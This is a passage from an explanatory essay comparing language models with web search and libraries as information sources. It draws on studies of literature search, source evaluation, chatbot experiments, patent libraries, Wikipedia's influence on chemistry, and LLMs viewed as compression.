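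A model's stored knowledge can also give someone the term they need to search for. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions was compact, a technical property he needed for a proof. In 22 seconds it gave him an argument based on the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had never heard of. Once he had the name, he could easily look the lemma up online and confirm that it existed. Gowers estimates that this saved him between one and three hours.

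The searches continued in 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, covers a Google study that ran its Gemini model on 700 of the Erdős problems. The researchers classed 13 as addressed. For eight of these, the model had found an existing solution in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed to be new. A register kept by the mathematical community lists about 80 AI-assisted literature searches. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao have also posted searches that found nothing. Bubeck and colleagues call such a result a "soft certificate" that no solution has been published. It is also useful, because a person searching alone rarely knows when to stop.

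Models now also solve such problems outright, so it has become harder to tell which kind of work a model has done. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Tao's description of a spectrum that runs from reproducing a solution in the training data towards recombining known techniques in a way that can amount to real research. They say it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls.

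### Experts, librarians and better search engines

A sceptic could reply that people solved the query problem long before language models. Experts know the vocabulary of their fields, librarians are good at turning vague requests into workable queries, and a forum question may reach the one person who remembers the right paper. There is good evidence for this. Swanson found the fish oil link without a language model, and *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out that he was not a physician. After AI systems produced a solution to Erdős Problem 728, a forum participant called KoishiChan looked for earlier work and found none. But *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says that KoishiChan had often found prior papers for other problems that AI had supposedly solved.

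But one has to know which expert to ask. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, had helped prove a theorem about covering a convex set with a small number of points. He gave GPT-5 the unpublished statement to find out where else it might apply. GPT-5 replied that researchers in multi-objective optimisation knew essentially the same construction by another name, and cited a paper from 2000. The connection looked so remote that he could have thought it was made up, but it was sound and led to an extension of the theorem. Zhivotovskiy says that he would otherwise have needed to ask several experts and have some luck. Forums have the same weakness. People had discussed Problem 339 on Bloom's site, but none of them came up with the solution before GPT-5 found it.

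Better search engines also answer part of the objection. Semantic search compares meanings, so it can match a searcher's phrase to a page that uses a different one, which is most of what Furnas and colleagues asked for. It uses a model that has learned from a large body of text which expressions go together, so the search engine itself now contains some stored knowledge. Such models can also suggest links that no document states. Smalheiser and colleagues describe a program that learned associations between words from millions of materials science publications and used them to propose new thermoelectric uses for known materials.

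Semantic search still requires a question, though. It would help the farmer if she asked why her pipe delivers so little water, but not if she had never suspected a problem. A good engineer would raise it unprompted, and so might a model. For someone who works with such an engineer, the model adds almost nothing on this point. Most people don't, and those who do tend to consult their colleagues only on questions they already know are important.

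## The cost of judging sources and reconciling them

After a search engine lists its results, the farmer still has to choose which pages to open, judge whether to trust them, find the figures she needs, resolve contradictions and decide when she has read enough. A model that answers her question directly spares her much of this work. How much this helps her depends on how long the work takes, how well she would do it and how often the model is wrong.

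### What to open and when to stop

Biologists use optimal foraging theory to explain what animals eat and how long they stay in one place. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied it to people looking for information. Their forager tries to maximise a rate,

R = U / (Ts + Th),

where U is the value of the information gained, Ts the time spent searching and Th the time spent handling what turns up, which for a web page mostly means reading it. The value depends on the task. A history of the waterwheel is worth nothing to the farmer this week, however good it is.

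She should rank the kinds of source by how much they yield per minute of reading, and open a lower-ranked kind only if it yields at least as much per minute as she gets from finding and reading the better ones. Suppose a government guide takes 10 minutes to find and 20 minutes to read, and gives her 12 useful facts. She then gains 0.4 facts a minute from guides. A forum thread that gives her 6 facts in 30 minutes of reading yields only 0.2 a minute, so she should skip it, however many threads the search engine lists. If each guide took an hour to find, she would gain only 0.15 facts a minute from guides, and the threads would be worth reading.

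Charnov's marginal value theorem gives the rule for when to leave a page. A reader should move on when another minute there would yield less than an average minute of the whole search, including the time it takes to reach the next page. People should therefore spend less time on each page as the rest of their search becomes more productive. A model that supplies plausible information in seconds raises that average steeply, so the theory predicts that people who use one will read less of everything else.

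Both rules assume that the forager can judge a source's value. Before she opens a page, she sees only its title, address and a short extract. In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) developed models of "information scent", which describe how people estimate a source's value from such cues. The cues can mislead, because an unreliable publisher can also buy a respectable-looking address and hire a designer.

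### Checking who is behind a page

In 2010 the Washington Post reported that a Virginia school textbook claimed thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy. No evidence supports this. The textbook's author had done her research online, and her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans.

For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members, split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, and advocates "reparative therapy" for gay people. Every fact-checker judged the Academy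 more reliable. Half the historians wavered between the two, and 60 per cent of the students chose the College. Seven historians commented on the College article's list of references, while students liked its bullet points and lack of advertisements.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average to see what other sites said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. Two of the historians and nine of the students never left the page. Another task used minimumwage.com, a site belonging to a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact-checkers discovered this connection, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians did, in about 6 minutes, and 40 per cent of the students, in about 7. One historian typed the site's name into Google as separate words and got a full page of results from the organisation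 she was trying to investigate.

The groups were small, and the task matched the fact-checkers' job. But historians also judge sources for a living, so the skill doesn't seem to carry over easily from archives to the web. Even at the fact-checkers' speed, tracing the owners of a dozen sites like minimumwage.com would take about 40 minutes. Background knowledge also helps. One of the two historians who worked like the fact-checkers noticed that the College's site linked to Focus on the Family, and guessed correctly that an evangelist had founded that organisation. A model with broad stored knowledge could give a searcher such background as soon as she asked.

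Checking can also leave people worse informed. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge popular news articles within days of publication and encouraged some of them to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first of five experiments, with about 3,000 people, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19 per cent. In another experiment, people rated an article both before and after searching. Among those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large when new participants judged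 the same articles three to six months after publication.

Aslett and colleagues attribute this partly to "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google showed people. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77 per cent returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", no search that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63 per cent of searches with both words did. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who saw unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not randomly assign people to good or bad results, so this comparison can't prove that the results caused the difference.

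Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment, so some of the effect may be a general readiness to believe a story after looking it up. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, however, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching for information about them. The farmer is unlikely to run into a data void about pipe friction, but she might well find one about a particular brand of turbine if searching for the manufacturer's phrases brings up mostly its advertising.

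### Extracting claims and settling conflicts

To do this work thoroughly, researchers write a systematic review, which gathers every study on a question by a stated method, extracts the results and weighs them together. Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, examined 195 completed reviews of medical treatments from a public registry and estimated that a review took 67.3 weeks on average to complete and publish. This is calendar time, including waits for journals and weeks when nobody was working on the review. Researchers also underestimate how long reviews take. For reviews of animal studies, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* gives a median of 11.5 months from start to submission, though the teams had planned on 6.8.

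Searching is only part of the work of a review. *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of medical librarians, found that librarians spent an average of 26.9 hours on each review, mostly designing search strategies and adapting them to different databases. The team then has to read what the searches return. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* implies that extracting the data from one study by hand takes about 36 minutes, so 40 studies would take 24 hours, not counting the time to compare them.

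Reconciling the results takes judgement as well as time. If two guides give the farmer different limits for taking water without a licence, one may be out of date or wrong, or they may apply to different countries. Sometimes both figures are correct but measure different things, as when two websites list different cargo space for the same car because one measured it with the rear seats folded. The farmer has to work out which explanation applies before she can use either limit.

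### Work that training has already done

Training does a version of this work in advance, once, for everyone who uses the model. If thousands of pages give the same formula for friction in a pipe, training repeatedly pushes the weights towards it, and one page with a misprint makes little difference. Within seconds, the farmer gets an answer that may reflect more sources than she could read in a year.

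However, training doesn't include checking who owns a website. Repeated claims have a strong influence on the model, even when the pages have copied one another, so a common mistake can outweigh a correct statement in a few specialist documents. Developers try to reduce this problem by filtering the training text and by training models on people's judgements of their answers. The farmer still can't see which sources most influenced the answer to her question, or why.

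She also loses information that a results page would have given her. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that traditional search gives people links to source material, shows them who published it, and lets them see whether different sources agree. An answer from stored knowledge normally comes without a source, so she has none to investigate through lateral reading. She can look up the claim, but if she copies the model's wording into a search engine, she may repeat the mistake of the people who searched for headlines.

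A model's answer can also hide disagreement between sources. Suppose nine guides recommend one type of turbine and a tenth, written for streams that nearly dry up in summer, warns against it. Anyone who read all ten would notice the warning, but a model may give its user the majority's recommendation without mentioning the disagreement, and the user would have no reason to ask about it.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how much variety survives. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and historical events in 12 countries. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped together claims with the same meaning. Their baseline was up to 40 top Google results for each topic, which they collected in January 2026. They scored each collection with a measure that ecologists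 use to count species,

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all statements that make claim i. If a collection contains ten claims in equal shares, D is 10. If one of the ten makes up 91 per cent of the statements and the others 1 per cent each, D is only about 1.6, because a reader would nearly always meet the same claim.

Google's results averaged 3,110 for diversity, nearly 19 per cent more than the 2,621 scored by the most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, since the sampling method favoured the models. Most models scored much lower. Wright and colleagues estimate that the models averaged about 940 using stored knowledge alone and about 1,600 with retrieved web pages. Among these models, larger ones were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and return to the same material. For five of eight countries, the models' claims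 about local people and events matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one.

Newer models generally did better than older ones, so the gap may be closing. But Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often reduced a wide range of valid answers to a few standard ones.

More diversity isn't always better, because Wright and colleagues did not score claims for truth, and a web page full of errors could raise the score for search. Few people read 40 pages or send 200 prompts about one topic, so the scores reflect what a whole population will come across more than what one person learns. The prompts were also general, such as a request for an essay on the topic, and a model may have minority views in its weights that it would produce for a user who asks what critics think.

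### People with chatbots and people with search engines

In one of the earliest controlled comparisons, Spatharioti and colleagues asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles by picking the SUV in each pair with more cargo space for its length. They randomly gave each person either a search engine or a tool that answered in plain language using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. People with the model took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for people with the search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate on routine pairs, at 95 and 92 per cent.

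The researchers had chosen the last pair because the model tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up. On this pair, 47 per cent of people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of people using search. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, and the two groups rated their tools equally reliable. In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, the researchers highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had assigned a probability of 50 per cent or less. Accuracy on the difficult pair rose from 26 per cent without highlighting to between 53 and 58 per cent with it.

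Current models would rarely make that mistake about a well-known car, but the experiment is still useful evidence of what people do when a model is wrong. People may check even less if errors become rare.

In most later studies, chatbots reduced effort without changing accuracy much. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a comparison of Microsoft's Bing Chat with ordinary Bing search on 24 tasks, in which people performed equally well with both but needed fewer clicks and less time with the chatbot. It also describes a study in which people checked claims faster with a chatbot's help than by reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately.

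Chatbots do not save time on every task. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a search engine. The chatbot group spent 479 seconds on average and the search group 329. The two groups learned about the same number of new arguments, 2.8 and 2.6, and reasoned about equally well when they explained their opinions. The study could have missed a small difference, and people had probably heard many of the arguments already. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also cite experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from a model's summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

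Chat did worst in an experiment on browsing. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, asked people in New York and New Jersey to choose an event from a catalogue of several thousand, with a chance of winning tickets to it. One group used menus and a keyword box, another used a chatbot that could answer only from the catalogue, and a third had both. The chatbot group took 26 per cent longer and valued their chosen events less than either of the other groups did. People with both tools valued theirs about 22 per cent more than people with only the chatbot. People without a menu asked for the kinds of event they already had in mind, some of which the catalogue didn't contain, and often settled for one of the first suggestions. More advanced models did not help. People looking for a particular artist or team did as well with chat as with menus.

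The chatbot in this experiment made little use of stored knowledge, because every answer had to come from the catalogue. Conversation alone therefore probably doesn't explain why people were so much faster with the model in the car experiment, where it could supply the measurements and do the arithmetic. A model can help people who don't know what to ask for only if it brings up options they haven't mentioned, and this chatbot mostly repeated their own ideas.

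### When checking uses up the time saved

Suppose the farmer can either read a dozen sources or ask a model and then check the claims that matter. The model's answer contains 40 claims, and 10 of them would change her design or put her on the wrong side of the law if they were false. These times are invented:

| | Dozen sources | Model and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding pages, or questioning the model | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |
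| Judging who is behind each page | 1 hour | – |
| Reading and taking notes | 4 hours | – |
| Settling conflicts | 2 hours | – |
| Checking 10 claims at 15 minutes each | – | 2.5 hours |
| Total if the model makes no errors | 8 hours | 3 hours |

Each error she finds costs another hour and a half, because she has to find the right answer and redo whatever depended on the wrong one. If S is the time for reading the sources, A the time for questioning the model, n the number of claims to check, c the time per check and r the time to repair an error, the saving disappears at an error rate of

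e = (S − A − nc) / (nr).

With her numbers, this limit is (8 − 0.5 − 2.5) / 15, or 33 per cent, so she saves time unless the model is wrong about more than a third of the important claims. If the model gave her sources that cut each check to five minutes, the limit would rise to 44 per cent. That increase is one way to measure the value of provenance.

The number of claims she has to check matters more. If 30 of the 40 were important, checking them would take seven and a half hours, and she would save no time even if the model were always right. The time she saves depends on knowing which ten to check, and a beginner may not know that the pipe's width is one of them.

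So far the example assumes that she catches every error. Suppose instead that she misses one in five, and that each missed error takes her 20 hours to deal with later, perhaps because she has to dig up the pipe. Using the model and checking its claims then takes an expected 3 + 52e hours. If reading also leaves her wrong about 2 per cent of the ten important claims, its expected time rises from 8 hours to 12. The two methods now take equal time at an error rate of about 17 per cent. If she trusts the model and checks nothing, her expected time is 0.5 + 200e hours, which passes 12 at an error rate of about 6 per cent. Checking saves her time only if the model is wrong about more than 1.7 per cent of the important claims, so not checking a very reliable model can be sensible.

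Measured error rates fall on either side of these limits. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, an average of 13 per cent of the items AI extracted from research papers were incorrect, rising to 25 per cent for costs. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* that two AI tools made up 4 per cent of the data they extracted. These systems had the papers to work from, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often a model errs when working from memory.

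Almost every number matters in a systematic review, so people have to check nearly all of the model's work. The measured time savings vary widely. With the custom version of ChatGPT, extraction and human review together took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes faster than working by hand. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which two researchers took 83 seconds per item with a model's suggestions, compared with 114 without, and were slightly more accurate. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomised trial in which the average time fell from 34.5 minutes to 27.5, a difference that could have been due to chance.

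Checking a model's claims also reveals little about what it left out. In the health economics study, the AI's extractions missed about 8 per cent of the data, and the reviewers could tell only because they had the papers. If the model never mentions that a stream may nearly dry up in summer, the farmer can confirm all ten of its important claims and still buy the wrong turbine.

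## What web search and online reference did for individuals

Public libraries, and later search engines and Wikipedia, let people look up things that had once required a specialist or a long journey. If those resources made people only slightly more capable, perhaps language models will too. Or perhaps search left the hardest parts of the work to the searcher, and models will help much more because they can do some of those parts. Both arguments depend on how much search helped.

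### The web against a university library

In *A day without a search engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013) compared people searching the web with people who had only a university library. They began with queries that users had typed into a major search engine and dropped those that made sense only online, such as a search for a particular website. They turned the rest into 305 questions, according to their 2010 draft. Half of the 244 participants searched for answers while the other half watched and logged the time. Searchers earned more for better answers. Those in the library could use its electronic catalogue and ask a librarian about two of their five questions.

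People searching the web found an answer to almost every question, while people using the library found answers to about 90 per cent. When both groups found an answer, the web searchers took 7 minutes on average and the library users took 22. On factual questions, 66 per cent of the web answers were correct, compared with 43 per cent of the library answers. The web searchers were also more confident, even though a third of their factual answers were wrong.

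These questions favoured the web, because people had originally typed them into a search engine. Chen and colleagues therefore added questions that people had sent to the Internet Public Library, an online reference service. The web's lead was smaller on these questions, which took 9 minutes on the web and 19 in the library, and raters judged the library's sources better overall.

Saving time can also make someone more capable. If a project needs 40 answers like these, finding them would take nearly 15 hours in the library, at 22 minutes each, but less than 5 hours on the web, at 7 minutes each. Someone with eight free hours could finish on the web but would get only about halfway in the library. Researchers can't detect this kind of gain in an experiment that gives people one question at a time and unlimited time to answer it.

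### Doctors, students and patients

Medical researchers have often tested people before and after a search. In *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) gave eight clinical questions to 44 doctors and 31 senior nurses in Australia. One question was whether the evidence supports putting drainage tubes in the eardrums of a child with normal hearing, which it doesn't. The participants had an average of 17 years of clinical experience and, according to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, 80 minutes to answer all eight questions.

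In one study, doctors and nurses answered 29 per cent of questions correctly from memory and 50 per cent after using an online retrieval system. In 7 per cent of cases, they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Before searching, nurses answered 17 per cent correctly, compared with 41 per cent for family doctors and 35 per cent for hospital doctors. After searching, the three groups no longer differed significantly. The nurses gained the most, though they had the training to understand what they found.

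Other studies measured very different gains. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* describes a study by McKibbon and colleagues in which 23 physicians chose their own sources. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, 48 students made diagnoses with and without Google. *Patients’ Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information* tested how well the public could identify minor ailments from written descriptions.

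| Who searched | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors and nurses | 29% | 50% |
| Physicians using their own choice of sources | 39% | 41% |
| Medical students | 64% | 76% |
| Members of the public, minor ailments | 11% | 44% |

The tasks differed, so the table can't show which kind of person benefits most from search. The public's large gain, for example, came on common complaints, which many websites describe in plain words. Comparing answers before and after a search also doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because people get a second chance to think.

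The physicians had a net gain of one correct answer in 46. About 11 per cent of their answers, or five, went from right to wrong, so about six must have gone from wrong to right. They took 13 minutes per question on average. Search is much faster than going to a library but slower than answering from memory, and a doctor with a patient waiting may not have 13 minutes.

In 2006, Tang and Ng tried Google on much harder problems, using 26 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Without knowing the diagnosis, they chose a few search terms from each record and looked in the results for a condition that fitted. They found the correct diagnosis in 15 cases (58 per cent), according to *Googling for a veterinary diagnosis*. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 38 and 77 per cent.

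The two doctors didn't attempt the cases without Google, so their results can't be used to measure how much Google added. One was a respiratory physician and the other a rheumatologist, so they knew which symptoms were unusual enough to be worth searching for. A patient with the same case record might well have searched for common symptoms such as the fever and tiredness.

### Patents and inventors

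Patents are a good test of whether easier access to public information matters. An inventor receives exclusive rights in exchange for publishing how the invention works, so the contents of every American patent were public long before the web. But to read and search the full collection, people had to travel to the patent office's headquarters or to a designated library. In 1975 there were 20 of these libraries, mostly in the industrial Midwest and on the East Coast. The patent office then began adding more, and by 1997 every state had at least one.

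Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared 45 of the new patent libraries with 267 libraries in the same states that held other government documents but no patent collection. In the five years after a patent library opened, the number of patents from people living within 15 miles rose by about 18 per cent relative to the comparison areas, or roughly three extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. Other versions of the analysis gave increases of 8 to 20 per cent.

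Libraries had to apply for the collections, so they might have applied where local invention was about to increase anyway. Furman and colleagues can't rule this out, but they give good reasons to doubt it. Patenting in the two sets of areas had followed similar trends before the openings. The order of the openings also looks haphazard, with Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, getting their collections before San Francisco. Some librarians said the annual training in Washington was one attraction.

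Several details suggest that the extra patents came from reading old ones. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where patents disclose the most useful detail, and it was much weaker more than 50 miles from the libraries. Most of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the region but already used in patents elsewhere. New inventors benefited about as much as established ones. The extra patents don't seem to have been worse, so the libraries probably did more than encourage people to file trivial ones.

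This is strong evidence that access can matter even when information is already public. When the library in Honolulu opened its collection, the patents stayed the same and only became easier to read.

The benefit also depended on what other sources people had. Furman and colleagues report in a 2018 working paper that the boost from patent libraries disappeared after the internet arrived. The web was a substitute for the patent library, since an inventor who could read patents at home gained little from a collection across town.

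### Wikipedia and chemists

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran an experiment to test whether an encyclopedia offers much to research chemists, who already have journals, colleagues and search engines. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, mostly from graduate courses. The researchers randomly chose about half to upload in January 2015 and held the rest back. The uploaded articles, or the pages that absorbed them, averaged more than 4,400 views a month.

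Thompson and Hanley then compared the wording of each article with that of chemistry papers published before and afterwards. Papers became slightly less similar to the articles that the researchers had held back, because science drifts towards new topics, but slightly more similar to the ones on Wikipedia. They estimate that each uploaded article influenced about 250 papers to some extent.

The influence on any one paper was small. The estimate was about one word in 300 in the study's first draft and one in 830 in a later draft. The figure of 250 is a rough calculation that assumes all the influence fell on the most closely related 4 per cent of papers, and it is scaled up from one publisher to all of them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 45 articles on econometrics, but these attracted only about 100 views a month each, too few to give a clear result.

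Wikipedia's influence was strongest in the introductions of papers and weakest in the methods sections. Chemists may have used Wikipedia mainly to relate their work to other research and less to decide what to do in the laboratory. But the study covered only papers published three to nine months after the upload, and most of those chemists had probably planned their experiments before the articles appeared.

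The first draft reported that people with poor access to journals benefited most. Later versions reported the opposite, with the clearest effect among authors in the richest quarter of countries. One explanation is that a summary is more useful to readers who can open the papers it cites, which would make Wikipedia and journal subscriptions complements. But the topics came from courses at universities such as Harvard and Cambridge, so they may have interested chemists in rich countries more.

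Thompson and Hanley also mention a study by Phillips and colleagues of a 1978 strike at the *New York Times*. During the strike, the newspaper's journalists kept writing about new medical research, but readers never saw their articles. Phillips and colleagues compared the studies in those articles with studies the newspaper covered in print, and found that coverage raised citations by 73 per cent in the first year. All the studies came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which many of the researchers who cited them could presumably read anyway. Here too, drawing specialists' attention to public knowledge changed what they used.

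### Mistaking access for understanding

Searching may also change people's judgement of what they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, asked some people to look up answers to questions such as how a zip works, and others to answer without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, and those who had searched rated themselves higher.

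The difference remained when both groups spent the same time and saw the same content, and even when the search found no answer. From nine experiments, Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. Participants who searched rated themselves higher than those who read the same explanations without searching.

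These ratings don't show that searchers explain things any worse. But people who overestimate their understanding may stop searching too soon or fail to ask for help. The farmer might read three pages about pipes and feel she understands electrical control as well.

Extra confidence is sometimes justified. When the medical students used Google, their average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, but they were also right more often. *Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?* better illustrates the danger of unjustified confidence. In that study, 33 trainee doctors answered 32 per cent of questions correctly and 28 per cent wrongly, and marked 40 per cent as unsure. They then used Google on questions they had got wrong or been unsure of. They answered 59 per cent of these correctly and 33 per cent wrongly, and were unsure about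 only 8 per cent.

The researchers concluded that wrong answers had increased, from 28 per cent to 33. But the second test left out the questions that the trainees had already answered correctly. If it included all the others, about 41 per cent of those questions had wrong answers before the search (28 ÷ 68), so Google reduced the errors. Even so, some trainees may have changed an "unsure" to a wrong answer, which is worse in a hospital, where an unsure doctor can ask a colleague.

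One well-known claim is that the internet weakens memory. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to save the statements remembered fewer of them later than those who expected it to erase them. In another experiment, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the font colour of words such as "Google", as if they were already thinking about looking up the answers.

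A team led by Colin Camerer repeated the colour experiment for a 2018 project on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and did not find the effect. The typing result has somewhat more support. Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well, but only if they had reason to trust the saving process. This may be sensible, since there is little point in memorising something one can reliably look up. But relying on lookup becomes a problem when the source is unavailable, or when someone needs to have several facts in mind at once to see how they fit together.

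### What carries over to language models

The argument that models will change little fits the question-answering studies best and the rest of the evidence poorly. In the question-answering studies, experienced clinicians with a retrieval system still got half their answers wrong, and web searchers got a third of their factual answers wrong. But the threefold saving of time and the 18 per cent rise in patents from putting public documents in a nearby library are both large. None of the question-answering studies measured whether people took on projects they would otherwise never have started.

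The lack of an obvious wave of catastrophic attacks since web search arrived is also only weak evidence that search was harmless, and even weaker evidence about models. If some kind of attack happened once in 50 years on average before the web, and search doubled that rate, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the following 25 years. The chance would be 61 per cent if search had made no difference.

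The patent library boost disappeared once people had the web, which is a better reason to expect little from language models. Models arrived after that, so a model that only offers another route to the same page should add about as little as a patent library did in 2005. The argument doesn't apply when a searcher could reach the page but didn't know what to type, or opened it and misunderstood it.

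Those failures are the basis for the opposite argument, that models remove the limits of search, and it has some merit. Chen and colleagues' web searchers nearly always found an answer, so their errors came mostly from choosing or interpreting sources badly. A model can take the question as asked and explain the answer, and today's best models would probably get most of the clinicians' eight questions right.

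But the person still decides what to believe. Suppose someone is right 50 per cent of the time with search and has a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. If she accepts the model's answer in half of all cases, without being able to tell when it is right, and relies on search for the rest, she will be right 70 per cent of the time (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50) and lose half of the model's advantage. If she always accepts its answer, she will be right 90 per cent of the time, but she will also adopt all its mistakes. The clinicians who abandoned correct answers after reading real documents could presumably do the same after reading a fluent wrong answer.

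Other limits had little to do with search. The new patent libraries helped people who had the means to develop an invention, and the chemists who read Wikipedia already had laboratories. People without equipment, money or practical skill gain less from any source of knowledge, including a language model. How much less probably depends on the task, so trials with language models have to test practical work as well as written answers.

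The evidence on who gains most is also mixed, and doesn't fully support either argument. Specialists had an advantage in choosing search terms, and chemists in rich countries seem to have got more from Wikipedia. Yet the nurses caught up with the doctors, and new inventors gained as much as established ones. People seem to have benefited most when they knew enough to use the information but had previously found it hard to get. A model could help more beginners benefit by explaining what they don't understand, but it could also give them the false sense of understanding that Fisher and colleagues found in people who had only searched.

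## Language models as lossy compression, and where that view fails

A search index leads users to complete pages. A model's weights are far smaller than its training text, and researchers often describe training as a form of compression. This description lets them quantify how much of the web a model keeps. It also supports the sceptical conclusion that if a model is only a degraded copy of the web, it can hardly help someone who can open the original pages.

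### Why prediction is compression

A compression program saves space by giving short codes to common items and long codes to rare ones. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the best code length for an item with probability p is −log₂ p bits, or binary digits. An item with probability 1/2 therefore needs one bit, one with probability 1/4 needs two, and one with probability 1/1,024 needs ten. To compress text well, a program needs good estimates of how likely each possible next word is, and a language model provides them.

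Suppose a file contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" and the recipient already has the first word. With invented probabilities, the rest costs:

| Next word | Model that has learned the fact | Model that has not |
|---|---|---|
| was | 1/4 → 2 bits | 1/4 → 2 bits |
| born | 1/16 → 4 bits | 1/16 → 4 bits |
| in | 1/2 → 1 bit | 1/2 → 1 bit |
| Florence | 1/2 → 1 bit | 1/1,024 → 10 bits |
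| Total | 8 bits | 17 bits |

Knowing Dante's birthplace saves nine bits. The average number of bits per word, 2 for one model and 4.25 for the other, is the cross-entropy, the loss that developers minimise in training. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains that a model with a lower loss on some text can encode that text in fewer bits without losing any of it.

Arithmetic coding uses the probabilities to turn the text into a file. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the possible next words in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the actual word, divides that part among the candidates for the following word, and so on. After "Florence", the remaining interval is 1/256 wide (1/4 × 1/16 × 1/2 × 1/2), so about eight binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. A recipient with the same model can recreate the divisions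 and use that number to recover the words.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) compressed data with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It reduced a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the standard program gzip. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so some of this was probably recall. But Chinchilla also compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size and recorded speech to about a fifth, beating PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, even though its developers had trained it on text.

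These figures leave out the weights, which the recipient also needs. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so including them brings the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 140 times its original size. The researchers also trained a model with only 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of the same text, and it compressed the full gigabyte to 17.7 per cent of its original size with its weights included. A model as large as Chinchilla saves space overall only when it compresses terabytes of data.

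### The blurry JPEG

Arithmetic coding is lossless because the model's weights and the compressed file together reproduce the original text exactly. A chatbot user has the weights but not the file, and so gets the model's predictions without the corrections stored in the file.

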